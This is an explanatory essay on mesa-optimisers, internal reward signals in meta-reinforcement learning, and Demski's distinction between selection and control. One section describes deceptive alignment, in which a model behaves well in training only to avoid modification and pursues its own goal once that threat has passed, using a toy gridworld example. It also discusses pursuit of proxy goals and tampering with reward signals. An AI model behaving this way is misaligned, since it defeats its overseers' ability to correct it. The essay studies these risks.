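# Learned optimisers with an internal reward signal, and Demski's distinction between search and control

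## What a learned optimiser is, and which signals count as reward

A learned optimiser is a machine-learning model that carries out optimisation when it runs, and that acquired this ability through training rather than from a routine a programmer wrote. Training is itself a form of optimisation, in which an algorithm such as gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model so that the model scores better on some measure. Often the trained model just maps inputs to outputs, but it may also plan, or learn from what happens while it runs. In that case training, the outer optimisation process, has produced an inner one. AI safety researchers took an interest because the inner process can work towards something other than the measure that the outer one improves. Biological evolution is the usual illustration. Natural selection favours genes that spread, yet the human brains it produced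 pursue food, company and status, and some people decide to have no children.

Much of the argument about learned optimisers is over what a model must do internally to count as one, and which of several reward-like quantities steers it. Discussing either question requires some terms from reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a single number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its actions from its observations, and it may be a lookup table, a neural network or an elaborate planning procedure. Designers define the task by deciding how to compute the reward. For example, they might give the agent one point for each maze exit it reaches.

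Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, usually with a discount on distant ones:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 on the third step from now adds 8.1 to the return.

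No agent knows its return in advance, so many algorithms learn a value estimate, a prediction of the return that will follow from a given state. A chess position can have a high value although no reward arrives until the game ends. After each step the algorithm can check its prediction against what has just happened, and the gap is the prediction error:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

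where $V(S)$ is the value estimate for state $S$. Suppose the estimate was 5, and the agent then receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state with an estimate of 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the error is $1 + 5.4 - 5 = 1.4$. Things went better than predicted, so the algorithm raises its estimate for the earlier state and, in many designs, makes the action that led onward more likely. Reward has to come first in this scheme. A value estimate is a prediction about reward and would have nothing to predict without it.

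A neural network contains two sorts of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the parameters that training sets, and they normally stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate results that the network computes from its current input, so they change as the input changes. A recurrent network passes some of its activations on from one time step to the next, which gives it a memory without any change in the weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses reward to change the weights. The algorithm collects experience, calculates which changes would have raised the return, and makes them. The idea of an internal reward is that something among the activations might play a similar role.

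### An optimiser by its structure

This vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They call the training process the base optimiser, and the criterion it uses to select among models the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. If the base optimiser finds a model that is itself an optimiser, that model is a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion it uses to select among its own possible outputs is the mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because a meta-optimiser sits one level above the base optimiser and a mesa-optimiser one level below.) The term "mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole trained network, not to a smaller agent inside it. The mesa-objective is whatever objective the base optimiser found that produced good performance on the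 training tasks, and no programmer specifies it.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights, and so does a planning algorithm that compares routes. Their example of a neural network that qualifies is TreeQN, an agent whose designers built a tree search over predicted future states into the network itself. They suggest that a sufficiently expressive network could learn a similar algorithm without anyone building it in.

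The definition is deliberately narrow. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it runs no search; the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, training shapes an ordinary image classifier to have low error, but the classifier does not itself look for ways to lower its error. A definition based on results would have trouble excluding either of them. Such a definition picks out what Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioural objective, which is the objective an observer would recover from a system's behaviour by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers a reward function from choices. Everything has a behavioural objective. A brick perfectly maximises the function that awards 1 for doing exactly what the brick does and 0 for anything else, but we learn nothing about bricks from this. A mesa-objective, by contrast, depends on which algorithm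 the model runs, so a claim about it can be wrong even when it fits all the behaviour observed so far.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger defended defining optimisers by their internal structure rather than their behaviour. Filan pointed out that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, and that researchers could say very little about the insides of networks, so a behavioural definition looked easier to work with. Hubinger granted the premise but replied that two models can behave identically throughout training, one by searching for ways to satisfy an objective and the other by using a large stock of heuristics, and then behave quite differently in new conditions. Because both models get the same training score, which one training produces depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to favour some solutions, such as simpler ones, over others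 that score equally well. Researchers have to know what each model looks like inside to judge which is simpler.

This is a good argument for defining optimisers by some internal structure, but a weaker one for choosing this particular structure. Hubinger and colleagues concede this in a footnote, where they assume that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, later objected that a system can steer towards an outcome without comparing options. Critics such as Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo found the definition too narrow to cover the dangers it was meant to capture.

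### When search should arise

The narrow definition supports an argument about when to expect mesa-optimisers, based on the task and the training method. Hubinger and colleagues suppose that any level of performance takes some minimum amount of optimisation, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. The base optimiser can do this optimisation during training by tuning heuristics into the weights, or the model can do it at run time by searching for a good action in its current situation.

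Let $P$ be the total number of bits that the base optimiser supplies, and $N$ the number of distinct situations in the environment, each of which needs its own policy. Let $x$ be the number of bits of optimisation that the model performs at run time, and $f(x)$ the number of training bits it takes to produce a model capable of that. The best split is then

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

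The base optimiser uses some of its training effort to produce the inner search and divides the rest among all $N$ situations. Run-time search is applied only to the situation the model is facing, so $x$ counts in full. Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(x) = N$, which means that strengthening the inner search is worthwhile until one more bit of it would take $N$ bits of training.

Suppose $f(x) = x^2$ and $P = 100$. With two situations, the best choice is $x = 1$, which raises the optimisation per situation only slightly, from 50 bits to 50.5. With twenty situations, the best choice is $x = 10$, which spends the whole training budget on building the search and gives each situation 10 bits, compared with 5 from pure heuristics.

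Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. The argument depends heavily on one of them, the assumption that every situation needs a completely distinct policy. Real situations share structure, and the base optimiser uses bits only once for a heuristic that works in a thousand of them, so the effective $N$ may be far smaller than the apparent variety of a task. The direction of the argument still holds, but nobody knows at what point search begins to win.

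Their other argument, about compression, is that training tends to favour simple models, and a search procedure can be a very short description of a very complicated policy. A general method for finding paths takes much less space than a list of every turn in a long maze. A base optimiser with a strong enough bias towards short programs might therefore produce a model that can solve any maze, even if the model was trained on only one. Search has no such advantage in tic-tac-toe, because a few rules are enough to play it perfectly. In 2019, the best chess, Go and shogi programs relied on hand-written tree search, and Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a network without it would have to learn something similar to play chess well.

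Several factors, however, make mesa-optimisers less likely to arise. Gradient descent improves a model in small steps, so it can reach a mesa-optimiser only through a series of models each roughly as good as the last, and half of a search algorithm may be useless. A penalty on run-time computation favours heuristics that training has worked out in advance. Hand-written search reduces the need for learned search. Memory, by contrast, makes search easier, because a recurrent network can spread a long computation over many time steps. Hubinger and colleagues did not estimate the net effect of these factors. They also chose not to give demonstrations, because they expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and because it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an optimiser without a general and precise definition of "optimizer".

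### How the two objectives come apart

If a mesa-optimiser does arise, its objective is out of the programmers' direct reach. With the simplifying assumption that the model finds the best policy for its own objective, Hubinger and colleagues write the relation as

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

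The base optimiser picks the weights $\theta$ by how well the resulting policy $\pi_\theta$ does on the base objective. The mesa-objective appears only in the second expression, where the model uses it to arrive at that policy. Selection acts on the mesa-objective only through behaviour, so any mesa-objective that leads to the same behaviour in training scores equally well on the base objective.

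Their standard example is an agent rewarded for reaching the door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" fit the training data equally well. In new mazes with blue doors and red objects, the agent may go to the doors, get lost and reach neither, or competently navigate to the red objects. In the last case, its abilities have carried over to the new mazes but the intended objective has not. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not robustly beyond it. Closing this gap is the task of inner alignment, which they distinguish from outer alignment, the older problem of choosing a base objective that captures what the programmers want.

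The most common form they describe is proxy alignment, in which the model pursues something that was only correlated with the base objective during training. A cleaning robot that pursues dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean floors well until it finds a potted plant, and then it will spill the soil to vacuum it up. Training can also favour proxies because they save computation. For example, a child who avoids stubbing its toe because it hurts doesn't have to work out how the injury would affect its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

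With enough varied training, information about the base objective probably has to enter the model, and Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Training may adjust the mesa-objective until it matches the base objective, which they call internalisation. Alternatively, the model may come to represent the base objective in its world model, and the mesa-objective may then change to point to that representation, so that the model pursues the base objective as represented there.

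A model may also know what training selects for without adopting it as a goal. In deceptive alignment, the model performs well only to avoid modification, then pursues its own objective once the threat of modification has passed. This requires an objective that extends across weight updates, some model of the selection pressure, and an expectation that the pressure will end. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example in which an agent wants to reach corner B of a grid in as many of five episodes as possible. The first two are training episodes that reward reaching corner A, and if the agent visits B during either one, A becomes its objective from then on. The agent therefore reaches B three times if it waits until training ends, but only once if it goes there immediately.

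### Why the mesa-objective need not be reward

An agent trained with reward does not necessarily seek reward. Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, argues this in *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), where he separates what a system has been optimised for from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. Bottle caps are heavily optimised but pursue nothing, and humans can pursue things other than what they were optimised for.

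Mikulik's main argument is that the reward function cannot be the policy's objective, because the policy has no access to the reward when it chooses an action. In the standard arrangement, the policy computes each action from its observations, and the learning algorithm then uses the resulting reward to change the policy between actions. The maze example supports this conclusion. The agent that goes to doors and the agent that goes to red things had the same reward in training, so the difference in their goals must lie in their policies.

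Mikulik infers too quickly that a policy without access to its reward does not pursue it. People work for a reputation after death that they will never observe, and a trained system could form a concept of its reward without ever receiving the number. Deceptive alignment, as Hubinger and colleagues describe it, depends on something similar. Mikulik's weaker conclusion holds up better. It says that the policy has, at best, some internal objective that represents the reward accurately, and that this representation can differ from the reward. He also says only that reward "standardly" plays this part in the training loop. Some designers feed the reward back to the agent as an observation. Others train a network to predict reward and have a planner maximise the prediction, so the system does optimise a learned approximation of reward.

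Alex Turner made a related case in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). His test for a "reward optimizer" is whether the agent reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He added a note in September 2023 limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from experience and build no model of the environment. His argument therefore doesn't settle the question for agents that observe or predict their reward.

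Mikulik also differs from the joint paper in reading "optimiser" as a metaphor for goal-directedness, without insisting on any maximising structure. He would be just as worried by a system that pursues its goal competently but far from optimally. So even among the five co-authors, search was not obviously the central concern.

### Four meanings of "internal reward"

Writers on these systems use "internal reward" to mean at least four different things. One example agent can illustrate the differences. It is a recurrent network that runs mazes with its weights fixed, and at each step its designers give it the score it has just earned as input.

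That displayed score is the reward input. It is a copy of the external reward, which the base optimiser used to set the weights, and the network receives it as input, along with the picture of the maze. The network's behaviour may depend on it heavily or not at all. Now that the weights are fixed, changing the official scoring rule affects the agent only if the display changes too. An experimenter can also leave the rule alone, falsify the display, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

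A value estimate is a prediction of future reward. For example, a quantity in the network's activations may rise when the agent turns into a corridor that usually leads to an exit, well before any score arrives. Such a quantity is easy to mistake for the agent's own reward because it rises when things go well. A commenter on the online post *agi will have learnt utility functions* defines reward as a signal that gives direction to updates and value as a forecast of future reward signals, and distinguishes both from a learned model of the reward. A researcher who finds a variable in a network that tracks future reward has therefore found evidence of a forecast, which may only be of the ordinary external reward.

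Internal reward in the strict sense is a signal that the trained system computes inside itself and that drives its own learning or choices while it runs. Suppose a network learns to run an algorithm in its activations that uses the prediction error formula, so that it gets better at a particular maze over an hour although no weight changes. Some quantity must then fill the role of $R_{t+1}$ in the formula. It could be the reward input, passed along unaltered, in which case the agent has an inner learning process but no reward of its own. It could also be a quantity that the designers never specified, such as a bonus for entering unfamiliar corridors, which training favoured because agents that explored found more exits. The prediction error as a whole drives learning in both cases, so finding one in a network does not show whether its reward term is internal.

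A represented goal is a description, within a system, of the outcome the system selects its actions to achieve, such as being at a door or at something red. Hubinger and colleagues call this the mesa-objective. A system can have such a goal without a learning signal. For example, a planner can represent the goal of reaching the exit, compare routes and take the best one without learning anything from the trip. An agent can also adjust its behaviour in response to an internal reward without representing any outcome.

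An agent's reward signal can favour one action while its goals favour another. People learn a great deal about what to do from pleasure and pain, yet someone may turn down a drug that promises enormous pleasure because they care what happens to their children. The difference matters when an agent can tamper with the signal. Setting the signal to its maximum succeeds if the signal itself is the goal, but it doesn't bring an agent that wants to reach a door any closer to it.

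## Agents that go on learning after their weights are frozen

The maze agent with fixed weights and a displayed score is a simplified version of systems that researchers built in 2016. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind built on a 2001 result by Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues. Hochreiter and colleagues had trained a recurrent network on a series of related prediction problems, also giving it the correct answer to the previous example at each step. After enough training, the network improved on a new problem from one example to the next, even with its weights held constant. Wang and colleagues replaced the correct answers with rewards. Duan, Schulman and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI did much the same in *RL²* (2016) at about the same time.

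The technique, called meta-reinforcement learning, trains a model by reinforcement on many related tasks so that it learns to adapt within each one. Hubinger and colleagues later described these two papers as the closest that existing machine learning research had come to producing mesa-optimisers.

### How the training works

The designers begin with a family of tasks, such as slot machines with different odds or mazes with different layouts. They draw one task at random, reset the network's activations and let it act. At each step the network receives its current observation, the action it took last and the reward that followed that action. It combines these with its activations from the previous step and produces a probability for each available action:

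$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1},\, o_t,\, a_{t-1},\, R_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ stands for the activations, $\theta$ for the weights, $o_t$ for the observation and $R_t$ for the reward that followed the previous action $a_{t-1}$. The two groups' setups differed slightly. Duan and colleagues added a flag marking the end of an episode and let the activations persist through several episodes of the same task, such as several runs through one maze. Wang and colleagues supplied the current step number in place of an observation in their slot-machine tasks, where there is nothing to observe.

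Meanwhile the base optimiser adjusts the weights. Leaving out the discount, it looks for

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t \right]$$

where $m$ is a task drawn from the family $\mathcal{D}$ and $T$ is the number of steps the network spends on it. Both groups used standard algorithms for this, trust region policy optimisation in one case and advantage actor-critic in the other. Both are model-free, so they build no model of the environment.

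The sum covers the network's whole encounter with a task, including the early steps when it cannot yet know which task it has. A policy that spends a few steps identifying the task can therefore score higher than one that commits at once, and training favours it even though nobody wrote a rule for when to explore. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the hidden state. It adds that this division into an inner and an outer stage is partly theoretical, since there is only one network, with no separate module inside it that does the learning.

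When training ends, the experimenters fix $\theta$ and present new tasks. The activations $h_t$ go on changing with every input.

### A worked example with two arms

Slot-machine tasks are called bandits, and each choice is an arm. Suppose there are two arms, A and B. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1, and a coin toss at the start of each task decides which is which. Wang and colleagues used this task as the easiest of their bandits with linked arms.

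Let $p$ be the probability that A is the good arm, given everything seen so far. If the agent pulls A and it pays, Bayes' rule gives

$$p' = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

and if A fails, 0.9 and 0.1 change places. The agent starts at $p = 0.5$. A pays, and $p$ rises to 0.9. A then fails, which takes $p$ back to 0.5. Two more payments from A bring it to 0.9 and then to $0.81/0.82$, or about 0.988.

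Each payment from A multiplies the odds that A is the good one by 9, and each failure divides them by 9. Pulls of B have the opposite effect. The history therefore reduces to the number of results favouring A minus the number favouring B. A network can store any quantity that rises and falls with this difference, not necessarily $p$ itself. It must keep that quantity in its activations, because its weights are the same whether A or B is good.

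An agent that remembers its results does better by the second pull. The first pull is a guess, with an average reward of 0.5. If the agent then stays after a success and switches after a failure, it is on the good arm with probability 0.9, and its average reward on the second pull is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. An agent with no memory of its results would average 0.5 on every pull.

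A base optimiser that rewards total earnings will thus push the network towards something like Bayes' rule. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that if training reaches its optimum, the network mimics the Bayes-optimal policy entirely through its activations. Rohin Shah later argued that the experiments should have surprised nobody, since any good policy for a task with a hidden fact has to depend on what has happened so far.

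### What stops when the weights are frozen

During training, the base optimiser uses each reward to update the weights, and the network also receives that reward as an input. For their tests, Wang and colleagues set the base optimiser's learning rate to zero, which stops the weight updates. The environment still computes a reward after every action and the network still receives it, so the agent's learning during the tests still uses reward.

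Removing only the reward input reduced performance to chance on every bandit task, including the easy one with payoffs of 0.9 and 0.1. This is unavoidable in a bandit task, because without the reward, none of the network's inputs depend on which arm is good.

The example also shows what each signal contributes. Suppose A is the good arm, the weights are frozen, and an experimenter inverts the display, so that the network receives 0 after a payment and 1 after a failure. When A pays, the network receives 0 and, if it follows Bayes' rule, lowers its estimate for A to 0.1. It then switches to B. B fails nine times in ten, but each failure is displayed as a payment, so the network becomes increasingly confident in an arm that earns it only 0.1 a pull on average. Changing only the official score would not affect the network's choices.

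Suppose that the display had been inverted throughout training. The base optimiser would have favoured networks that treat a 0 as a sign of success, and the trained agent would perform as well as one trained with the normal display. So the external reward determines, through the weights, how the network uses its reward input. Once the weights are fixed, the network uses that input as evidence about which task it is facing.

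Nothing in this example requires an internal reward in the strict sense. The number $p$ is an estimate of a fact about the machine. It gives a value estimate for A, the expected payment $0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$, which is about 0.89 when $p$ is 0.988. This value estimate is a forecast of the ordinary external reward, and the only reward signal in the calculation is the copy that the designers supply.

### How well the inner learners do

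Duan and colleagues compared their trained networks with hand-designed bandit algorithms. Thompson sampling draws a set of odds from the current probabilities and plays the arm with the best odds in that draw. UCB1 adds a bonus to arms it has tried less often. The Gittins index is the Bayes-optimal method when an agent plays for ever with discounted rewards, though Duan and colleagues had to approximate it. Each arm's odds were independent and uniformly random. The table gives total reward, averaged over 1,000 machines.

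| Task | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network matched or slightly beat the designed methods on short tasks but fell behind on the longest one. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to imitate recorded play by the Gittins method, and it did as well as the Gittins method itself. The architecture could therefore run a better learning algorithm than the one reinforcement learning had found. The pattern was similar in randomly generated environments with ten states and five actions. Over 10 episodes the network earned a reward of 156.2, against 150.2 for the best designed method, but over 100 episodes it earned 1,913.7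 against 1,973.9.

Wang and colleagues got comparable results on two independent arms, after training on 20,000 machines with 100 pulls each. Their networks lost less reward to bad choices than Thompson sampling or UCB did, but more than the Gittins method did. These results average the best five of 100 sampled settings of the learning rate and discount, so they reflect the method's performance when well tuned rather than in a typical run.

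They were mainly interested in tasks with some structure to exploit. When the two arms' probabilities always summed to 1, as in the worked example, networks trained on such machines did about as well as the Gittins method and better than networks trained on independent arms. But the same networks did worse when the arms were independent. An agent that has learnt to treat every payment from A as evidence against B may settle on A when it pays 60% of the time and never try B, which pays 90%.

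In the two-armed example the agent gives up no reward by exploring, since a pull of either arm gives the same information. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a task with eleven arms in which the agent had to give up immediate reward to get information. One of ten ordinary arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount indicated which arm gave 5. The agent had five pulls. Trying the ordinary arms one after another, and staying with the best one once it is found, earns 11 on average. Pulling the eleventh arm first and then the best arm four times earns about 20.5. The trained network used this second strategy, giving up some immediate reward on its first pull, although its training reward had no term for gaining information.

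Inner learners can also adjust how fast they learn. Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, tested a network on arms whose odds were stable for a while and then changed often. They fitted a simple learning rule to its choices, which moves the estimate for an arm by some fraction of each prediction error. The fitted fraction was higher when the odds were changing, as it should be, and about 37% of the network's units tracked how changeable the odds were. The fraction was also orders of magnitude above the base optimiser's learning rate of 0.00005. This comparison is loose, because the learning rate scales changes to weights while the fraction scales changes to an estimate, but it does rule out the idea that the network simply runs a copy of the algorithm that trained it.

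Training succeeded less consistently when the task involved images. Wang and colleagues adapted an experiment that Harry Harlow had done with monkeys in 1949. The agent sees two unfamiliar pictures, one worth 1 and the other −1 throughout a short block, while their positions change at random. Successful networks guessed on the first trial and chose correctly from the second trial on, with pictures they had not seen in training. With the best settings, 43% of training runs reached this level for one architecture and 26% for a simpler one. In the 2018 version, 14 of 50 networks did. All the runs had the same rewards and tasks, so the right conditions don't guarantee a competent inner learner, at least with the training used in these experiments.

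### A model-free method and model-based behaviour

An experiment with the two-step task seems to bear directly on whether a trained network might plan. Neuroscientists use this task to distinguish two ways of learning from reward, model-free and model-based. A model-free learner repeats actions that were followed by reward, while a model-based learner works out what to do from its knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes.

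In the version that Wang and Kurth-Nelson used, the agent first chooses between two actions. The left action leads to state 1 with probability 0.8 and to state 2 otherwise, and the right action does the reverse. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these reward probabilities have a 2.5% chance of swapping before each trial.

Model-free and model-based learners respond differently to a reward that follows an unlikely transition. Suppose the agent chooses left, happens to land in state 2, and receives a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again, because left preceded the reward. But the reward is evidence that state 2 is the good one, and choosing right is more likely to lead there. If the agent was undecided before, it should now assign probability 0.9 to state 2 being the good one. Ignoring the small chance of a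 swap, the expected reward is then about 0.31 for left and 0.69 for right, so a model-based learner switches to right.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained a network for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, fixed its weights and tested it on 300 more episodes. The network switched as a model-based learner would, even though a model-free algorithm had trained it. Wang and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2016 with slightly different odds. In that experiment too, performance fell to chance without the reward input.

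In 2016 Wang and colleagues doubted that the network looks ahead. They pointed out that a model-free system can make the same choices if it represents the situation suitably, and they suspected that their network worked this way. In 2018 Wang and Kurth-Nelson offered more evidence that the network does look ahead. They examined how rewards and transitions up to five trials back affected its choices, and argued that the pattern ruled out a model-free alternative. They also compared the prediction errors computed from the network's value output with those of two reference algorithms. The model-based algorithm's errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors, and the component unique to the model-free algorithm accounted for almost none.

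This is good evidence that the network's value estimates reflect the task's structure, but much weaker evidence that the network plans. The transition odds never changed, so the agent only had to learn which state was currently good, and the model-based reference algorithm tracked exactly that. This makes the task nearly the same as the two-armed bandit. A network can keep one number for its belief about the two states and follow a fixed rule, "left if state 1, right if state 2", that training has stored in the weights. A planner that compared both actions afresh on every trial would make the same choices, so behaviour in this task cannot show which of the two the network is doing.

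### Changing the signal while the weights stay fixed

Wang and Kurth-Nelson also did something close to falsifying the reward that the agent receives as input. They wanted to model an experiment in which researchers had blocked or triggered dopamine release in rats. Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain, and on the standard theory its release carries a reward prediction error. To model the experiment, they split the agent into one recurrent network that estimated value and another that chose actions, and gave the second network the prediction error as input instead of the reward.

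The agent chose between a safe arm that always paid 1 and a risky arm that paid 4 with a probability of either 0.125 or 0.5, so the better arm varied. With the weights fixed, the experimenters altered the prediction error fed to the network that chose actions, but left the payments unchanged. In one condition they subtracted 4 whenever the risky arm paid, in another they subtracted 1 whenever the agent took the safe arm, and in a third they added 1 whenever the risky arm failed. The agent's preferences shifted as the rats' had, away from an arm when the signal for its payments was lowered and towards the risky arm when the signal for its failures was raised.

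A trained agent's choices can therefore follow the signal it receives even when that signal no longer matches the reward. However, the altered signal was the only evidence about payments that reached the network choosing the actions, so this tested whether the agent depends on the signal, not which of two sources it prefers. The agent also had no reward of its own in this test. Its value estimate entered the prediction error, but the reward term still came from the designers' scoring rule.

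Wang and Kurth-Nelson proposed that brains work in a similar way, with dopamine slowly changing the connections of the prefrontal cortex until activity in that region carries out a faster kind of learning. Their evidence came from simulations. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a later animal experiment that gives the idea some support. In a task where the rewarded option reversed, learning across sessions relied on changes to the connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session relied on the region's activity.

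### From recurrent activations to a context window

All of this depends only on some memory of past actions and rewards, which need not come from recurrence. Wang and colleagues discuss a maze in which the goal moves to a new place in each episode. An agent with memory took about 100 steps to find the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits, while a network that received only the current image showed no such improvement.

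Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, keep the earlier part of an interaction in a context window and process it again for each new output. Researchers have recorded reinforcement learning algorithms as they improved at a task, and trained transformers to predict each action in those records from the history before it. On a new task, these transformers improve from one episode to the next with no change in their weights, and in some cases they need less experience than the algorithms whose records they learnt from.

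The base optimiser in these experiments minimises prediction error, so reward never sets the direction of a weight update. Rewards reach the model only as entries in the histories it reads, and it learns to use them because the algorithms that produced those histories did. A system can therefore learn from reward while it runs, even if it was never trained to obtain reward.

A language model with frozen weights also receives a reward input when its prompt contains its previous attempts at a problem and a score for each. The scores can affect the next attempt only through the model's activations. Improvement alone doesn't show that the model is learning from the scores, because it may improve just by reading its earlier attempts. An experimenter can test this by keeping the attempts and shuffling the scores, much as Wang and colleagues tested their bandit player by removing its reward input.

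## Demski's distinction between selection and control

A slot-machine network that only keeps a running count and follows a stored rule runs no search, so by Hubinger and colleagues' definition it is not an optimiser. Abram Demski questioned this restriction in *Selection vs Control* (2019), an online essay responding to their work. He argued that people use "optimiser" for two different kinds of thing. A selection process tries out and compares many options, then outputs one. A control process takes only one path and uses feedback to steer along the way. Demski had no formal definition of either, and tried to clarify them through examples.

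### Measuring optimisation by the size of the target

His starting point was a measure that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, had proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Yudkowsky asks how small a target a process has hit. To answer, an observer needs an ordering of the possible outcomes from worst to best and a way of counting them. If $\Omega$ is the set of possible outcomes and the process achieves outcome $x$, its optimisation power is

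$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{|\{y \in \Omega : y \succeq x\}|}{|\Omega|}$$

where $y \succeq x$ means that $y$ is at least as good as $x$. The fraction is the chance of doing this well by picking an outcome at random, and the logarithm turns it into bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a small case. A process that achieves the second best of eight outcomes has hit a target of two in eight, which is 2 bits. The best outcome would have been 3 bits and the worst 0. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits.

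If the outcomes form a continuum, there is nothing to count. The fraction then becomes a probability under some default distribution, which describes what would happen without any optimisation:

$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P_{\text{default}}(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

The measure ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to correct this by measuring each outcome's value relative to the worst one, but then adding a bad enough outcome with zero probability could make the score arbitrarily low.

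### Many options or one path

Demski's example of selection is simulated annealing. The algorithm builds a candidate, such as a setting of a neural network's weights, scores it, tries a variation and repeats. Early on it accepts some worse candidates to avoid getting stuck, and at the end it outputs one candidate. Yudkowsky's measure works well here because the program contains both the set of candidates and the scoring function, so an observer can compare its output with a random draw from the same set. Someone still has to decide how to weight the regions of a continuous set, which is perhaps why Demski calls the situation only "fairly objective".

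Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which flies only once. Its sensors pick up the target's heat, its fins move, and each adjustment changes where the missile will be when it makes the next. No list of possible flights exists. To say that the missile has hit a small target, an observer has to compare the actual flight with flights that never happened, and decide which of those to include.

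The decision can greatly change the answer. Suppose the missile passes 10 metres from an aircraft. If an unguided missile would have passed through a random point in a disc 10 kilometres in radius around the aircraft, the chance of coming at least this close is one in a million, and the guidance system is credited with about 20 bits. If the crew aimed well enough that even an unguided missile would have passed within 100 metres, the chance is one in a hundred, and the credit for the same flight falls to 6.6 bits. The observer may also have to supply the preference ordering, because a controller need not contain any representation of its purpose.

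Yudkowsky might not regard this as a defect. He describes the measure as how much an outcome would surprise someone who assumed there was no optimiser, so it was always relative to somebody's beliefs. It can therefore be evidence that something is optimising, but it is a poor guide to what happens inside the missile.

### From a bottle cap to a chess program

Demski then asked when a controller becomes something like an agent, and went through five systems.

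| System | Senses and acts | Represents its target | Models the world | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, as a set temperature | No | No |
| Plant | Yes | Not in any obvious place | No | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Yes | Yes, simply | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A bottle cap cannot respond to anything, but a thermostat has a feedback loop. It senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off when the temperature differs from its target. Demski describes plants as very complex thermostats that achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings. A plant copes with far more than a thermostat does, although the thermostat represents its target and the plant apparently doesn't, so having an explicit target is not a good sign of how capable a controller is.

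The guided missile is the hardest case for Hubinger and colleagues' definition. It can track its target in a simple model of the world and use the model to work out how to reach it. But it may do this with a formula, such as one that turns the missile in proportion to how fast the direction to the target is changing. Demski wasn't sure how real missiles work. If they work this way, they don't search, so they have no objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, even though they contain a model and a represented goal.

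A chess program is a controller too, because it has to win the game it is playing and each move affects the result. But it chooses each move by examining many possible moves and scoring them separately, which is selection. Demski agreed that a controller with a search inside it is clearly agent-like, but he thought that systems become agent-like before this stage. He argued that other dividing lines deserved study too, without claiming that Hubinger and colleagues had drawn theirs in the wrong place. A powerful controller without a search might still be severely misaligned, though it would not plan a betrayal. He also suggested that someone might invent a measure of "control power" on which bottle caps would score very low and thermostats much higher.

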